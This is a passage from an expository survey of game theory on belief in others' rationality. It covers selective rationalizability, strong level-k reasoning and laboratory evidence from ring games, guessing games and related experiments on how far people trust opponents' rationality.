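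In his example, Ann can offer a bribe to Bob, a public officer. If she does not, both get 0. If she does, Bob can accept the bribe or report her. Reporting her gives her −2 and him 0. If he accepts, Ann can carry out her plan, which gives them 1 each, or repent and go to a prosecutor, which gives her −1 and him −3. Under backward induction, Ann offers the bribe, Bob accepts it, and Ann carries out the plan.

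Now suppose Bob has announced that he would report a bribe, and everybody initially takes Ann to believe him. A rational Ann who believes him offers nothing. If she offers a bribe after all, Bob cannot continue to think both that she is rational and that she believed him:

- If he concludes that she is irrational, he may expect her to repent. Reporting is his better choice if he thinks the chance of this is above 1/4. Ann can then consistently believe his announcement, and she offers no bribe.
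- If he concludes that she did not take him seriously, he still thinks her rational and expects her to carry out the plan. He therefore accepts. Ann can work this out in advance, so she cannot go on believing the announcement.

Catonini's selective rationalizability gives priority to rationality, as in the second case. It first completes the elimination for common strong belief in rationality, then starts a second elimination that allows only beliefs that also fit the players' initial theories about each other. When a move contradicts this combination, players keep every order of belief in rationality that the move allows on its own and give up the conflicting part of the theories. The theories can therefore narrow the prediction of strong belief in rationality but never extend it. An earlier concept, strong-Δ-rationalizability, gives priority to the theories, as in the first case, and can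 predict that Ann offers no bribe, which strong belief in rationality excludes.

If a theory is incompatible with the players' reasoning, selective rationalizability rules out every plan. In the bribe game, this means the announcement is not credible. Catonini does not specify whether the players then ignore the theories or still use some part of them. The same happens in the three-move game if Bob promises to pass. A rational Ann who trusted him would pass and then take, so Bob would do better to take first. Here both concepts rule out the promise, because nobody ever has to think Ann irrational to believe it.

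The better order of priority depends on where the theory comes from. Catonini argues that a non-binding agreement is mere talk, so a player who sees someone depart from it will doubt that person's belief in the agreement before doubting their rationality. That seems right for Bob's announcement. But if everyone in a country knows that officers always report bribes, someone who offers one may well look irrational. Neither concept allows for degrees of confidence, so slight trust in the announcement has the same effect as firm trust.

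### Moves that reveal a level

In the level-*k* models described earlier, a player is certain that the opponent is exactly one level below. In a game with successive moves, the player may discover before the game ends that this belief is wrong. Schipper and Zhou (2024), in *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form*, let players revise it. Under their strong level-*k*, a level-*k* player assumes at each move that the opponent has the highest level below *k* that could have led to that point. If there is no such level, the player falls back on the anchor.

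Suppose the anchor in the three-move game makes taking and passing equally likely at every move. At level 1, each player then gives the other a one-half chance of passing, which is above the threshold of 1/3. The two versions of level-*k* give these plans:

| Level | Ann, strong level-*k* | Bob, strong level-*k* | Ann, ordinary level-*k* | Bob, ordinary level-*k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass, then take | Pass | Pass, then take | Pass |
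| 2 | Pass, then take | Take | Pass, then take | Take |
| 3 | Take at once | Take | Take at once | Take |
| 4 | Take at once | Take | Take at once | Take or pass |
| 5 and above | Take at once | Take | Take at once, or pass, then take | Take or pass |

The two versions differ at level 4. A level-4 Bob is certain that Ann is at level 3 and will take at once. In ordinary level-*k*, he chooses his whole plan in advance, so this certainty makes him indifferent between taking and passing. In the strong version, if Ann passed, he would realize that she could not be at level 3. He would then believe that she is at level 2 and will take at the end, so he would take before she could. Schipper and Zhou prove that if the anchor gives every plan some probability, the outcomes of strong level-*k* are among those of ordinary level-*k*.

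Under this concept, as under strong belief in rationality, players explain a surprising move by the most sophisticated reasoning consistent with it. In Lin and Palfrey's cognitive hierarchy version, players instead update the probabilities they assign to all levels of reasoning below their own as they observe moves.

Strong level-*k* and strong belief in rationality can still disagree at every high level, as the game with the option to leave shows. Suppose the anchor makes *B* and *S* equally likely. A level-1 Ann expects 2.5 from entering and choosing *B*, so she leaves with 3, while a level-1 Bob chooses *S*. A level-2 Bob cannot explain Ann's entering by level-1 reasoning, so he falls back on the anchor and chooses *S* again. A level-2 Ann expects Bob to choose *S*, so she also leaves, and the same happens at every higher level. Bob never infers that a rational Ann who enters must intend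 to choose *B*, because no level of Ann enters.

If leaving pays Ann 2 instead of 3, a level-1 Ann enters and chooses *B*. A level-2 Bob therefore answers with *B*, and from level 3 upwards Ann enters and both choose *B*. Strong belief in rationality predicts this outcome for either payoff. The strong level-*k* prediction reverses when the payoff from leaving crosses 2.5. Schipper and Zhou point out that this is awkward for experiments, because an experimenter controls how much money subjects receive but not how much they value it.

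## Experiments on what people believe about others' rationality

Experimenters have to infer what people believe about one another from their choices. The round in which a player's chosen action is deleted gives an upper limit on how many steps the player reasoned about rationality, but no lower limit.

### Why the best-known games reveal so little

In Rosemarie Nagel's guessing game of 1995, each player names a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins a prize. Researchers usually classify a guess near 33 as level 1, because it is two thirds of 50, and a guess near 22 as level 2.

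These guesses put almost no limit on a player's belief in rationality. Suppose that at least five players name whole numbers and split the prize if they tie. Naming 99 is a best reply if everyone else names 100, because it wins outright. Only 100 is never a best reply, so the first round deletes it. The second round deletes 99, but 98 survives because it wins when everyone else names 99. Each round deletes one number, so 33 survives 67 rounds and is consistent with 66th-order belief in rationality. If payoffs instead fell steadily with the distance from two thirds of the other players' average, the first three rounds would delete everything above about 67, 44 and 30, and 33 would be consistent with first-order belief at most. Under either rule, a player who expects an average of 50 can name 33 without believing that anyone else is rational.

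In the 11–20 game every amount is rationalizable, so no request shows a limit on how far a subject reasons about rationality. Brandenburger and colleagues conclude that the distribution of levels in these two games does not show how far people reason about rationality. The 11–20 game does provide evidence about ability, however. *Does Level-k Behavior Imply Level-k Thinking?* (Jin 2018) reports that most subjects in Arad and Rubinstein's experiment used at most three levels, although undercutting by one is very easy. Arad and Rubinstein inferred that these subjects stopped because of their beliefs about others, not because they were unable to reason further.

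### Ring games

Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, arranged four players, here called Ann, Bob, Carol and Dan, in a ring. Each player's payoff depends only on their own action and one neighbour's. Bob's payoff depends on Ann's action, Carol's on Bob's, Dan's on Carol's, and Ann's on Dan's. Ann has a dominant action, so rationality alone predicts what she does. Predicting Bob's action also requires first-order belief in rationality, Carol's requires second-order belief, and Dan's requires third-order belief.

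Subjects play every role in two versions of the ring, which differ only in Ann's payoffs. Friedenberg, Kets and Kneeland (2016), in *Bounded Reasoning*, illustrate the method with two players. In their first version, Ann's *a* earns 4 more than her *b* and 6 more than her *c*, whatever anyone else does. The second version has the same three rows of payoffs under different labels, so that *c* is now her best action, *a* comes next and *b* is worst. Bob's payoffs are the same in both versions:

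| Bob chooses | Ann chooses *a* | Ann chooses *b* | Ann chooses *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 20 | 14 | 8 |
| *b* | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| *c* | 0 | 16 | 16 |

If Bob is certain that Ann is rational, he chooses *a* in the first version and *b* in the second. If he thinks her payoffs don't affect what she does, he has no reason to change his choice between versions.

Kneeland turns this into a rule for identifying exact orders. The rule assumes that people whose belief in rationality ends before it reaches Ann do not respond to changes in her payoffs. Suppose a subject in Bob's role switches as predicted, but chooses the same action twice as Carol and twice as Dan. Deletion alone shows that this subject holds *at most* first-order belief. With Kneeland's assumption, the subject holds exactly that. Her results were these:

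| Condition | Subjects who meet it | Subjects who meet it and go no further |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 93% | 22% |
| Also first-order belief in rationality | 71% | 27% |
| Also second-order belief | 44% | 22% |
| Also third-order belief or higher | 22% | – |

Ring games may overstate people's order of rationality, because the chain of payoffs follows the same path as the chain of beliefs and so prompts people to reason along it. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2021) warn that the choice of game can affect the order of rationality an experimenter identifies, and even invalidate it. To address this, they designed a modified version, the e-ring game, and compared how the same people did in e-ring games and in standard games.

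### Following the payoffs without trusting the player

Kneeland's assumption fails if Bob is only 80% sure that Ann is rational and expects her otherwise to choose the only row that contains her lucky number, 6. That row is her worst in both versions. In the first version, his best reply is still *a*. In the second, *c* earns him 16 and *b* only 14.8 on average, so he chooses *c*. He has taken Ann's payoffs into account, but he does not choose what he would if he were certain she was rational.

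Friedenberg, Kets and Kneeland looked for such people in Kneeland's data. They distinguish rational players, who maximise expected payoff, from players who follow some method, such as a rule of thumb, that may or may not do so. A subject may reason through many steps about other people's methods while trusting their rationality for only one or two. They found that 38% of subjects reasoned at least four steps about methods, and 54% of those subjects reasoned fewer steps about rationality than about methods.

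Friedenberg and Kneeland later built rings with four actions per player to test this properly, and ran them online with 295 undergraduates at University College London. They compare the *most* steps about rationality that a subject's choices allow with the *fewest* steps about methods that the choices require. When the required number is larger, the subject can follow a longer chain than the one on which they trust others' rationality. For example, only Ann's payoffs change between the two versions, so a subject who switches actions as Dan must expect Carol to switch, because Bob will, because Ann will. The table counts the 267 subjects whom the researchers could classify:

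| Fewest steps about methods | At most 1 step about rationality | At most 2 | At most 3 | 4 or more allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 36 | 21 | – | – |
| 3 | 17 | 17 | 4 | – |
| 4 | 40 | 46 | 3 | 44 |

Half of the subjects followed the change all the way to Dan, but four fifths reasoned at most two steps about rationality. There was a gap between the two numbers for 159 subjects, or 60%. Friedenberg and Kneeland conclude that limited ability does not explain where these subjects stop. The subjects' doubts may have been sensible, since among those who took four steps about methods, subjects with a gap would have earned £14.61 on average against other subjects' actual choices, compared with £13.31 for those without one.

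Mistakes are the main rival explanation. To test it, the experimenters randomly assigned subjects to one of two pairs of games. The pairs differed only in how Ann's inferior actions were arranged. Her best actions and everybody else's payoffs were the same, so careless subjects should err in the same way in both groups. But among subjects who took at least two steps about methods, 28% of one group made a particular pair of choices as Bob, against 1% of the other. The corresponding differences for Carol and Dan could be due to chance. Mistakes are therefore harder to rule out for the 66 subjects with a gap who chose as predicted in Bob's role and first departed from the prediction as Carol or Dan.

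### When a neighbour sees the other player's move

Jin separates ability from doubt by changing the order of moves. Suppose a subject chooses correctly as Ann and Bob but not as Carol. She may be unable to work out what Bob will do, or she may doubt that Bob believes Ann is rational. To tell which, Jin lets Bob see Ann's action before he moves. Bob then needs no belief about Ann, so the subject can predict his choice if she thinks both are rational. Jin classifies her as limited by ability if she still fails, and attributes her earlier choice to her beliefs if she succeeds. For subjects who had failed only as Dan, Jin uses a similar game in which Carol moves after Bob.

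Of the 184 participants, 179 provided enough data:

| Stopped in the simultaneous games after | Subjects | Limited by ability | Driven by belief | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 50 | 21 | 21 | 8 |
| 3 steps | 39 | 20 | 15 | 4 |

Jin infers that both causes are common. Among subjects who stopped after two steps, the belief-driven ones scored much higher than the others on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a measure of cognitive ability, which supports the split. Among subjects who reached three steps or more, the differences were not significant.

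Some of the people Jin considers limited by ability may only be unsure whether others are rational. Suppose a participant is 70% sure that Ann is rational and 70% sure that Bob is, and treats the two as independent. She is then only 49% sure that both are. With Jin's payoffs, she can rationally choose as predicted in Bob's role, where only Ann's rationality matters, but not in Carol's role when Bob moves second. This can happen without any cognitive limit if she thinks a mistake would lead Bob to the action that makes a different reply best for her.

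The classification may also err in the other direction. Jin points out that it is easier to work out how Bob responds to a move he has seen than to imagine what Bob thinks about a move he has not seen. Someone who can do only the easier task is still classified as belief-driven. The experiment therefore gives a lower bound on how many people have trouble thinking about others' thoughts.

### Different opponents and a lesson

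Other experiments test whether people reason further against cleverer opponents. They compare play against graduates and undergraduates, people with high and low test scores, or chess grandmasters and students. If Ann takes more steps of reasoning against a grandmaster than against a student, it may seem that her own ability did not limit her against the student.

Whether people respond to their opponents' cognitive ability varies between people and between games. Jin reports that in repeated guessing games studied by David Gill and Victoria Prowse, only people with higher cognitive ability responded. Sotiris Georganas and colleagues found a response in undercutting games but not in two-player guessing games.

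Even a clear response could have other explanations. Friedenberg and colleagues note that people may put more effort into reasoning when they face a stronger opponent, so their ability to follow the chain of reasoning might change. Ann may also reason no further about grandmasters and just expect them to choose different actions.

Alaoui, Janezic and Penta teach some subjects how to solve the game while keeping their opponents the same and untrained. If the lesson changes how subjects play, their own understanding probably limited them before; if it doesn't, their view of the opponents more likely did. Hoelzemann, Kneeland and Yoram Halevy describe the main finding as an interaction between people's own limits and how they reason about the opponent's reasoning.

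Friedenberg and Kneeland object that this design cannot show whether a subject's trust in others' rationality is more limited than her own ability to reason. If the lesson raises her ability, her trust may rise too or stay the same, and her new choices alone do not show which limit applied before. The lesson may also change her beliefs about how an ordinary player thinks, and so affect belief as well as ability.

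### A preference for predictable opponents

Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland look for people who think an opponent may be rational but cannot predict what that opponent will do. The level-based models leave such people out. One participant wrote, "my head is hurting from this back-and-forth thinking ad infinitum".

The experiment compares two games. In the smaller one, Bob has a dominant action, so Ann can get 12 if he is rational. Her payoffs in the larger one are these:

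| Ann chooses | Bob chooses *A* | Bob chooses *B* | Bob chooses *C* | Bob chooses *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0 | 12 | 13 | 11 |
| *b* | 4 | 14 | 0 | 6 |
| *c* | 10 | 0 | 11 | 12 |
| *d* | 13 | 8 | 6 | 0 |

Bob's payoffs were chosen so that, if level 0 picks at random, he chooses only *B* or *C* at every higher level. If Ann reasons in levels and thinks Bob is above level 0, she therefore expects more than 12 and prefers the larger game. Even if she thinks Bob may be at level 0, the larger game is still better for her. But all four of Bob's actions are justifiable, so if Ann believes only that he is rational, she cannot rule out *A*, against which *a* earns nothing. She may then prefer the smaller game, where she can predict his choice from his rationality alone.

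Subjects chose an action in each game and then stated how much playing it was worth to them. They did this once against an undergraduate and once against a doctoral student in economics. Across the full sample of 235 people, subjects valued the smaller game at least as highly as the larger one in 54.9% of the 470 comparisons, which the level-based models never predict. An earlier draft reports a share of 64% among participants who believed their opponent was rational. The paper infers that about half of the choices reflect difficulty in predicting the other player.

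Near-random answers are unlikely to explain why the share is so close to one half, even though the two games may differ by only a point or so. 67% of subjects ranked the games the same way against both opponents, while independent answers would match for about 50%, given how often people preferred each game against each opponent. A simple taste for small games is also an unlikely explanation, because the people who preferred the predictable game did not value two other small games, used as controls, more than other subjects did.

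The remaining third ranked the games differently depending on the opponent. For 21% of subjects, only the undergraduate was hard to predict, and for 12%, only the doctoral student was. Hoelzemann, Kneeland and their co-author had expected the more sophisticated opponent to be harder to predict. These results suggest that people fear erratic play at least as much as superior reasoning.

### Known opponents and stated beliefs

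Experimenters can remove doubt about an opponent's rationality by using a computer opponent that is certain to be rational. In *Measuring higher-order rationality with belief control*, Chen, Fong and Lin (2025) had people play ring games and guessing games against computer players described to them as fully rational. The same people showed higher levels of rationality against the computers than against humans, and their levels against the computers were fairly stable from game to game. Doubt about other people therefore accounts for part of the usual shortfall in measured rationality. The shortfall that remains against the computers seems to reflect limited ability, unless subjects did not fully believe the description. The description may also have acted as a hint by prompting people to think about what a perfectly rational player would do.

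Some artificial opponents are less well defined. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) describes a guessing-game experiment with human opponents and large language models, the systems behind chatbots. As the title indicates, people expected the models to cooperate as well as to be rational, so a change in someone's guess against a model does not measure belief in its rationality alone. To measure beliefs about human opponents, the experimenters gave each subject 17 tokens, one for every other participant in the session, to distribute over 20 equal ranges of numbers. They could then check whether the subject's own guess was a best reply to this forecast.

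Friedenberg and Kneeland avoided asking people for their beliefs because a question about what Bob thinks Ann thinks may prompt reasoning that would not otherwise have happened. Jin reviewed earlier work and found mixed evidence on whether such questions change how people play and whether people act on the beliefs they state. In one experiment, only 66% of choices matched the stated beliefs.

When researchers have asked subjects about their beliefs, the answers have cast doubt on some standard interpretations of how people play. In *Epistemic Experiments*, Healy asked subjects how much they liked each outcome, what they expected others to do, and what they thought others believed. In the centipede game, selfish players passed early because they believed, correctly, that altruistic opponents would pass back. Passing was therefore a best reply to opponents with different preferences, although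 an observer who looked only at the money would have concluded that these players were irrational or doubted their opponents' rationality. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, many subjects cooperated even though they knew it would bring them an outcome they liked less, so doubts about a partner's rationality can be justified.

Calford and Chakraborty, in *Higher-order beliefs in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (2025), found that most subjects' first-order beliefs were inconsistent with their higher-order ones. If Ann's forecast of Bob's choice does not fit what she thinks he expects, she may doubt his rationality or misread his preferences, but she may also never have connected the two beliefs, a possibility that type structures exclude.

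Gill and coauthors (2026) combined people's strategies in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their stated beliefs about others' strategies, and classified a substantial share of them as level 1 or level 2. Cognitive ability and experience both predicted higher levels. This again suggests that ability matters, though it may also affect what people believe about others.

### Which belief structures fit

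Probabilistic belief fits the ring games better than certainty does. In one of Friedenberg and Kneeland's two groups, Bob can choose as predicted only if he is at least 77% sure that Ann is rational, while in the other 58% can be enough. Both figures assume that he thinks Ann's worse mistakes are no likelier than her milder ones. If subjects trusted Ann's rationality either completely or not at all, this difference would not affect their choices. But 22% of subjects in the 58% group chose as predicted in all four roles, compared with 11% in the 77% group.

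The same pattern appears across laboratories. As the minimum confidence that the payoffs require rose, the share of rational subjects who chose as predicted in Bob's role fell from 76% in Kneeland's experiment to 57% and 48% in the two later groups, and to below 18% in an experiment by Charles Sprenger and a co-author.

The evidence on whether confidence declines or stops abruptly is weaker. In Kneeland's data, 76% of rational subjects also held first-order belief, 62% of those held second-order belief, and 50% of those went further, which looks like a gradual decline. In the later experiment, the corresponding shares were 51%, 38% and 86%, which do not fit that pattern. Both sets of figures also compare different people. To show that one person's confidence falls, an experimenter would have to vary the confidence that each step requires and see where that person stops. Somebody who is 80%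 sure at every order might stop after two steps because the third requires 85%. The ring-game data therefore cannot distinguish a falling confidence sequence from constant *p*-belief.

These experiments do count against a single cut-off for everyone. Half of Friedenberg and Kneeland's subjects followed a chain of four steps, but roughly half of the people Jin tested could not manage one more step, even with most of the guesswork about beliefs removed. A population with both kinds of people fits these results better than a common limit on thought or a common level of trust.

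Beliefs about rationality also depend on the opponent. People trust a computer described as rational more than they trust other humans, and a third of the participants in the magic-mirror experiment found only one of the two kinds of student predictable. Belief graphs can represent these differences because each arrow concerns a particular person, but they would need a probability on every arrow to match the ring-game results. A single value of *p* for all opponents would not capture the differences, and neither would a distribution of levels measured against one group and applied to another.
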